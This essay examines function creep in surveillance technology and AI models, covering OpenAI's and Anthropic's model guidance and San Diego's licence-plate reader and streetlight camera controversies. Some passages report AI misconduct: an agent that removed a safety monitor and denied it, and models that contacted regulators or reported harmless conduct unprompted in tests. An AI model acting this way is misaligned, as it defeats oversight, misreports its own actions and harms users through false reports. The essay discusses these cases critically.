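The 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec adds guidance on memory and other context. A model should "not use or mention context merely because it is available" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). In one example, a woman has told the model she is pregnant, and it must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. The same principle would count against deciding which families to visit based on what a pupil told a counselling chatbot.

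The guidance could also slow creep within a conversation history. A model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and an inferred preference can't override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If the counsellor once got an exception for a single ranking, the model shouldn't take that as permission to produce one every week.

Another change weakens a safeguard. The 2025 version required models to limit side effects, including gaining access to more systems or data, and nobody could override this rule. Mowshowitz notes that it is now a user-level principle, so users can explicitly override it. This may make little difference in practice, since users could already authorise many side effects, but wider access is a common first step towards a new use.

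Anthropic's approach relies more on judgement. In January 2026 the company announced an 84-page constitution for training Claude, meant to instil "good judgment" and "ethical character" (Sibarium, 2026, *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*). In it, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately and to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such efforts have always needed, like a soldier who won't fire on protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to real checks, and whether people are acting openly. A reviewer looking for function creep would ask similar questions about checks and openness.

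The constitution is less strict about everyday requests than the recipe example suggests. If a company deploys Claude to support one software product and a user asks a general coding question, Claude should usually help, because the company would probably want it to. A deployer who wants a firm limit should therefore state it explicitly. The roles in OffTopicEval included explicit prohibitions, which may partly explain Claude Opus 4.1's high score.

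OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for preferring a chain of command to this kind of judgement. The company aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Rules are also easier for auditors to test. But rules written in advance can miss harmful uses that nobody foresaw, and people monitoring for function creep are looking for new uses.

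Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely they follow it. A week before the revision, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, as Constantin also reports. A deployer should check a model's account of what it did against a log that the model can't alter.

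### Purpose limits built into narrow systems

Designers can restrict what a plate reader or a face-recognition gate does, even though the system can't ask what a request is for. Fantin and Vogiatzoglou proposed building purpose limits into police AI systems, so that the software pauses for human review when a use goes beyond its purpose. Such limits are easier to build into a narrow system than into a language model because designers can list the narrow system's few functions.

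The company gate could return only "admit" or "don't admit" and keep no entry times for managers to export. The employer would then need an update to add attendance tracking, and the gate could block its installation unless both the employer and the works council, which represents the workers, approved it electronically.

However, a pause can harm people who are waiting for a decision. Suppose a welfare office uses software to help process 2,000 claims a week, and the software pauses 5% of them for review because officials have started using a new data source. If each review takes half an hour, the office needs 50 hours of staff time a week. With one reviewer working 35 hours, the backlog would grow by 30 claims a week, and some of those people might be unable to pay their rent.

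That is a strong objection to stopping the whole system, but a weaker one to pausing only the new use. The office could keep deciding claims with the old data while someone reviews the new source. Where even a short delay is dangerous, as in a search for a kidnapped child, the software could allow the use and require a review the next day. The designers should also decide in advance what happens if nobody reviews a case in time. For welfare, it would make sense to keep paying existing claimants so that the office's delay doesn't harm them.

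Frequent pauses can also make human review less careful. Reviewers who approve 99 out of 100 cases will probably start approving them without reading, and a new use could get through with a human signature that makes it look properly authorised. An office should record how long reviews take and how many end in refusal.

### Should a model report its users?

This became a practical question in May 2025, when Anthropic described a test of Claude Opus 4. The model worked for a fictional drug company, where it had access to email and instructions to act boldly in line with its values. When it found evidence that the company planned to falsify trial data, it emailed the US drug regulator. Anthropic said this happened in unusual test conditions, where the model had broad access to tools and was encouraged to take initiative.

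The best argument for having a model report function creep is that automation removes potential witnesses. A police force compiling a list of protesters by hand would need clerks and analysts, any of whom could refuse or talk to a journalist. If one official can do the work with a model, there may be nobody else in the force who knows. The protesters can't complain about a list they don't know exists, and a model that declines without reporting the request leaves the official free to try another model.

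But a model can easily get the facts wrong. When it released Petri, a tool for testing models, in October 2025, Anthropic found that some models tried to report a company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A model also lacks context that a colleague would have, such as the police chief's explanation for the "Employment Background" search in Davidson. Someone could also plant false documents to make a model report a rival.

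A model that reported suspected wrongdoing would make many false reports because models handle so many sessions. Suppose 100 of 10 million sessions involve serious wrongdoing, and a model reports 90% of those and 0.01% of the rest. It would make 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one report in 12 would be correct. These figures are hypothetical, but a false-alarm rate of 0.01% is probably optimistic for a model that can't interview anyone.

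Reporting could also make models less useful. People ask models about their health, their debts and their worst thoughts, and employees ask whether something at work is legal. If they feared the model might contact the authorities, many would stop asking, including some who would otherwise have learned that a plan was illegal and dropped it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both decided, for now, that their models should not report misconduct without authorization. OpenAI's 2025 Spec prohibits models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, including by whistleblowing, and leaves referrals to its own staff. Anthropic's constitution says that reporting severe misconduct could be right in principle, once a model has exhausted other options. But it tells Claude to rule this out in practice because Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements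 for handling such reports. Claude may still raise concerns, decline, or use a reporting channel that an authorized person has approved.

An approved channel seems the better choice for function creep. Much function creep is lawful, so there may be no offence to report, and calling the police would achieve little when they are the ones widening a system's use. A school board could authorise its assistant to send the board a short notice whenever a request falls outside the declared purpose, describing the type of request without naming any pupil. A mistaken notice would waste a few minutes of the board's time. Staff should know about the channel from the start, since a hidden one would be surveillance they hadn't agreed to.

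## Who responds when drift is found

A notice to a school board achieves little unless somebody on the board has to act on it. In January 2024, San Diego's police found in an internal audit that a wrong setting had let other Californian agencies search the city's new licence-plate readers, which the city's contract and policy prohibited. Flock, the supplier, corrected the setting the same day. But the police left the episode out of their annual surveillance report and didn't tell the city council until 13 June 2025, almost 17 months later. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) calls the omission a mistake. It puts the number of outside searches at 12,914, although its daily figures add up to 12,814.

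The police chief called the access "an honest miss", according to KPBS (2025), and the quick repair supports that. The department evidently had no working rule requiring it to tell anyone outside.

### What should happen after a signal

A response procedure should settle in advance who receives a signal, how fast they must act, what stops in the meantime, who may approve the new use and what happens to the data. For the imaginary town with 19 plate readers, it could look like this:

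| Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | A reviewer outside the unit that runs the cameras | Saves the log and settings, and has an administrator block the use in question |
| Three working days | The reviewer | Decides whether it looks like an error, individual misuse or a new use, and tells the council and any other agency involved |
| 30 days | The police chief | Ends the new use or publishes a request to approve it, with the proposed wording |
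| 90 days | The town council | Votes on the request; without a vote, the new use stays off |
| 30 days after the decision | The reviewer | Checks that the police have carried it out, and publishes the outcome |

Having deadlines matters more than their exact length. The second deadline is based on a request from San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board, a volunteer panel that asked the police to notify it within three business days whenever they used surveillance equipment under an exception for urgent circumstances.

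Usually only the new use should stop. A town that finds its officers checking where pupils live can block those searches and go on looking for stolen cars. Suspending the whole system makes sense if nobody can separate the uses, or if the log has too little detail to identify them.

The town can keep properly collected plate records until their normal deletion date. It should move the results of an unapproved use, such as a list of families' movements, to a store that only the reviewer can open, because the people affected may need them for a complaint. Once any claims are over, the town can delete the results and ask everyone who received a copy to do the same. It should keep the log throughout, since the log may be the best evidence of what happened.

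### San Diego's streetlights

In 2016, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights from a General Electric subsidiary, equipped with energy-saving LEDs, cameras and sensors. City staff promised lower energy bills and public data on traffic and parking. Voice of San Diego, a local news site, reported that fighting crime never came up. Goodman and Paul (2020), in *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance*, argue that the contract nevertheless made police use likely from the start, because a close reader would have seen that the lights could carry video cameras and that city agencies could get the data.

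Police realised in 2018 that one of the roughly 3,000 cameras overlooked a murder scene. The first video they obtained cleared someone they had arrested. Slashdot's *San Diego's Police Are Using Video from 'Smart' Streetlights*, quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum, says they accessed 99 more over the next ten months, and the number had reached as many as 175 by early 2020. The cases included murders and kidnappings, but also vandalism and illegal dumping. Over five days in May and June 2020, police used the cameras at least 35 times in connection with Black Lives Matter protests.

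The city had let the police write their own rules for access, according to Voice of San Diego's *Streetlight Surveillance San Diego* (2020). Most residents learned of the cameras from the press in 2019.

The city then found it hard to stop. Its contract expired in June 2020, but Ubicquia, which had bought the technology, offered to keep the cameras running for the police for free, even after they stopped collecting traffic and environmental data. The mayor, Kevin Faulconer, accepted. For a while, the cameras were used only for policing, which nobody had mentioned as a use in 2016.

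In September, Faulconer ordered the cameras off until the council passed rules for them (Smart Cities Dive, 2020). But the city couldn't turn off the cameras without turning off the lights. Marx describes in *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of “Sustainability”* how Ubicquia's chief executive offered to write a software switch, then said he would be happy to help once the city paid for earlier work. Cutting the internet connection didn't stop the recording, and police with warrants could still fetch footage by hand until the devices fell into disrepair.

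Before signing a contract, a town should test whether it can switch off one function without the vendor's help and without losing the others. Otherwise, it may be unable to carry out an order to suspend a use.

### What the surveillance ordinance achieved

San Diego's council first voted for a surveillance ordinance on 10 November 2020. City employees' unions, including the police union, had the right to review it, and the final version passed only in August 2022. According to Cities Today, it requires the Privacy Advisory Board to review every surveillance technology and the council to approve it. In July 2023, before any technology had completed this process, the council narrowed the definition of surveillance technology and gave the city more time to comply (City of San Diego, 2023).

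On 1 August 2023, the council approved a new system of 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers. The board had objected that the police hadn't given it enough information about vendors, AI features and safeguards. This time the declared purpose was police work. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy Smart Streetlight* lists investigating violent crimes and serious traffic offences as the primary purpose, but it also allows felony investigations involving property. The separate policy for the plate readers was looser, and an officer conceded to the board that it would allow a search over the theft of a $10 grocery item.

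Counting refusals understates the effect of such an ordinance, since police may tighten a policy to win a vote or never propose a system they expect the council to reject. On 9 December 2025, the council voted 5 to 3 to keep all 54 police technologies, according to Tamrat. But the board had advised the police to stop using plate readers unless they adopted dozens of changes, and Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reports that the department agreed to accept or consider most of them.

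The annual reports were a weaker point, and they had problems beyond the missing searches. In a memo to the council, *San Diego Police Department's 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025), the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board complained of high-level figures that it couldn't easily verify. The police had reported no policy violations for most technologies, but the board believed they had done so without a rigorous, independent review. The department also refused to say how many trail cameras and covert recorders it owned.

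The board could also be unfair. The readers had helped with 294 investigations, and the board divided that number by more than 140,000 searches to conclude that only 0.2% of searches had been useful. But one investigation can involve many searches, so the 0.2% isn't a success rate.

Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft examined Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance in *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019). They found notable cases in which government employees failed to recognise that a technology under review relied on algorithms or machine learning. Reviewers who miss this are unlikely to ask what a software update could add.

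### How the council ended the programme

San Diego's council had less control after the December 2025 vote than it might have expected. That month, two members asked the police to consider other vendors and review the existing contract. In April 2026, Axios reported that the police had quietly signed a new deal for Flock technology. In June, the council voted to continue with the plate readers.

By October, one long-time supporter had changed sides because residents feared the cameras were helping immigration enforcement. On 12 November, McWhinney (2026), in *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim*, revealed a use few people had considered. Internal affairs investigators suspected an officer of having a sexual relationship with a domestic violence victim and had used the readers to look for both their cars.

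The department said its policy allowed the searches and that it had used the readers in six misconduct investigations, according to The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026). That defence makes the searches look more like function creep than individual misuse. The allegation under investigation was serious, but the victim had done nothing wrong, and people who supported cameras for catching criminals had reason to feel misled.

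The ordinance's annual review lets the council alter or cancel its approval of a technology, and the council president brought the review forward from December. A KPBS report, republished as PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), describes the vote on 16 November as a turnaround. The council voted 7 to 0 to withdraw its approval of the readers, and withdrew its approval of the streetlight cameras in a second vote. PANA, which works with immigrants and refugees, had campaigned for this outcome.

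By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators had lost access, according to the *San Diego Union-Tribune* article republished as PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). The city kept images police had already saved as evidence and began working with Flock to erase the rest. The council acted within four days of the disclosure, but the searches dated from August 2025, 15 months earlier.

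### Which body should decide

| Body | Independence | Knowledge | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's management | Low, because it may have wanted the new use | High | Hours or days |
| Vendor | Low, because the deployer is its customer | High for settings, low for individual cases | Hours for a setting, months for a redesign |
| Elected council | Moderate, because members answer to voters but often rely on the police for information | Low unless someone briefs it | Days to a year |
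| Regulator | High if the deployer can't influence its budget | Good on the law, patchy on daily use | Months or years |
| Court | High | Limited to the case, but it can order people to produce records | Usually years |

These ratings are rough judgements, and San Diego illustrates several of them. The department and Flock corrected an improper setting within a day, but management then didn't tell the council. A regulator's advice was slow to take effect. California's justice department told police in October 2023 that state law didn't allow them to share plate-reader data with federal or out-of-state agencies. San Diego's police still shared data with such agencies in 2024, including US Customs and Border Protection, and didn't issue a formal order against it until May 2025.

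Courts are even slower. Aaron Ogletree waited a year and a half for a ruling on the scan of his bedroom. But courts can obtain records that the other bodies never ask for. The Norfolk lawsuit, for example, forced the city to produce logs that none of its staff had read.

An elected council depends on others for facts, and this is its main weakness. In Washington, D.C., questions from council member Christina Henderson led the police to stop giving other departments direct access to the city's license plate data at the start of 2026. NOTUS's *D.C. Won’t Say How It’s Using Its Flock Cameras* reports that the police also introduced a yearly audit, but still wouldn't disclose who had used the data in 2025 or why. Henderson said she was "supremely curious" about what had happened that year.

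It seems best to split the work. Management can stop a use immediately, so it should be required to, but it shouldn't approve the use afterwards. An independent reviewer should report directly to the elected council, which decides whether the use can resume. Regulators and courts can then deal with cases where the others fail or collude. At a private employer, a works council could take the elected council's place.

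### Cancelled contracts and state laws

San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off its network of mounted plate readers, but many smaller places did so first. At least 30 localities cancelled their Flock contracts or deactivated their cameras between the start of 2025 and February 2026, according to *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that Albany, California, rejected a replacement contract with fewer cameras in September, as its Flock deal ended.

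Some of these places had tried stricter rules first. Police in Flagstaff, Arizona, left Flock's national and statewide networks, shared data with only two local agencies and cut retention from 30 days to 14. The mayor hoped this would be enough but concluded that residents had lost trust in Flock. The council ended the contract.

The trend isn't uniform. Flock said early in 2026 that new police customers significantly outnumbered those leaving. In October, a three-month pilot of plate readers on Los Angeles streetlights went ahead after an attempt to add more safeguards failed, according to *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026).

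State laws have had mixed results. California bars local police from sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies, yet a 2026 audit found that San Francisco's network had been searched on behalf of both (Bradley, 2026, *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*). Santa Cruz found other California police running what looked like immigration searches. These laws may well have reduced direct access, but not searches by local officers on another agency's behalf. Oregon's new logging requirement could at least make such searches easier to notice. Sarah Hamid of EFF argued in Times of San Diego (2025) that vendors create a "false sense of security" by suggesting that one department's policy can control where its data goes.

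Canceling ends new searches of a city's cameras, but it may not reduce immigration or protest searches overall. Nearby Chula Vista, National City and La Mesa were also using Flock in December 2025, so someone who drives out of San Diego could still pass a Flock camera. A better test would compare regions where several cities left with similar regions where none did, counting the contested searches and the number of cameras each search covered. Flock has made that study harder by masking the logs.

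### Expiry dates and short retention

All these responses depend on someone noticing function creep. Expiry dates and deletion also limit creep that nobody notices.

An expiry date changes what happens if a council does nothing. In San Diego, the readers stayed on unless a majority voted to remove them, but in Albany the contract was about to end, so supporters needed a majority to keep any cameras. An expiry date forces supporters to make their case again, with a record of what the system has been used for. It doesn't guarantee a different decision, and San Diego's council would presumably have renewed its approval in December 2025.

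The expiry date has to apply to access as well as payment. San Diego's first contract expired in June 2020, but the police kept using the cameras because the vendor stopped charging. A better clause would require the vendor to disable all accounts on the expiry date unless the council had voted to renew.

Deleting records sooner leaves less data for a new use to draw on. Washington's 67 cameras scan about 400,000 plates a day, and police keep the records for up to three months. At that rate, they could hold about 36 million scans at once, compared with 2.8 million under a seven-day limit.

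*Flock tightens guardrails aimed at stopping cops from abusing its license plate cameras* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Flock made seven days its standard retention period in August 2026, but that each customer can still choose a different one. Retention limits can also increase over time. San Diego's original streetlights deleted video after five days, but the police kept it for 15 days under the system approved in 2023.

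Deletion has little effect on searches for where a car was yesterday, and none on hot-list alerts, which happen as the car passes. It also doesn't remove copies that officers have saved. Short retention should never apply to the audit log, because a reviewer needs it to detect gradual change.

### Consent or ratification

When an organisation finds function creep, it can stop the new use or openly approve it. Approval has democratic appeal because elected members debate the use in public, attach limits and answer for their votes. In 2021, for example, Singapore passed a law that narrowed the police powers its disclosure had revealed.

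Critics can reply that such votes only approve what has already happened. By the time a council votes, police rely on the system and can point to solved cases, while residents who were harmed may not know it. The head of San Diego's police union presented the 2023 decision as a choice between public safety and emboldening criminals. Officials who expect approval afterwards also have less reason to ask first.

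San Diego's 2023 vote was less open to this charge because the old cameras no longer worked and the council was deciding whether to buy a new system, so it could have refused without switching anything off. A council is in a weaker position when it votes while a new use is still running, which is a good reason to suspend the use first. The council should also see the harms and failed searches alongside the successes, and deal with the earlier breach separately so that approving the use doesn't excuse it.

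### The police case against strict rules

Police argue that strict rules deter useful work. In October 2026, San Diego's mayor, Todd Gloria, said that limiting plate readers amounted to "making life easier for criminals". The police credited the system with about 600 investigations and more than 400 arrests since 2024, including those of six homicide suspects. They also said it contributed to a fall of more than 20% in vehicle theft from 2023 to 2024, although vehicle theft fell nationwide that year.

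The drawbacks of a rule depend on what it requires. The Privacy Advisory Board wanted police to get a warrant for any plate data more than 24 hours old, unless someone's safety was directly at issue. If a family came home on Sunday to find that burglars had broken in on Friday, police would need a judge's approval to check which cars had passed. Some officers would probably not bother for a minor burglary, and the burglar might go free.

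Requiring a reason seems to deter much less. San Diego's police had to enter a case or incident number from late January 2024, but they kept using the system, making more than 140,000 searches that year. The rule may still have stopped some useful searches.

Weak rules can also hinder useful police work. Raul Campillo, a council member who had supported the readers as a proven tool against serious crime, withdrew his support after learning of the internal affairs searches. A rule against using the readers for staff investigations would have affected six cases, but without that rule the police lost the readers entirely.
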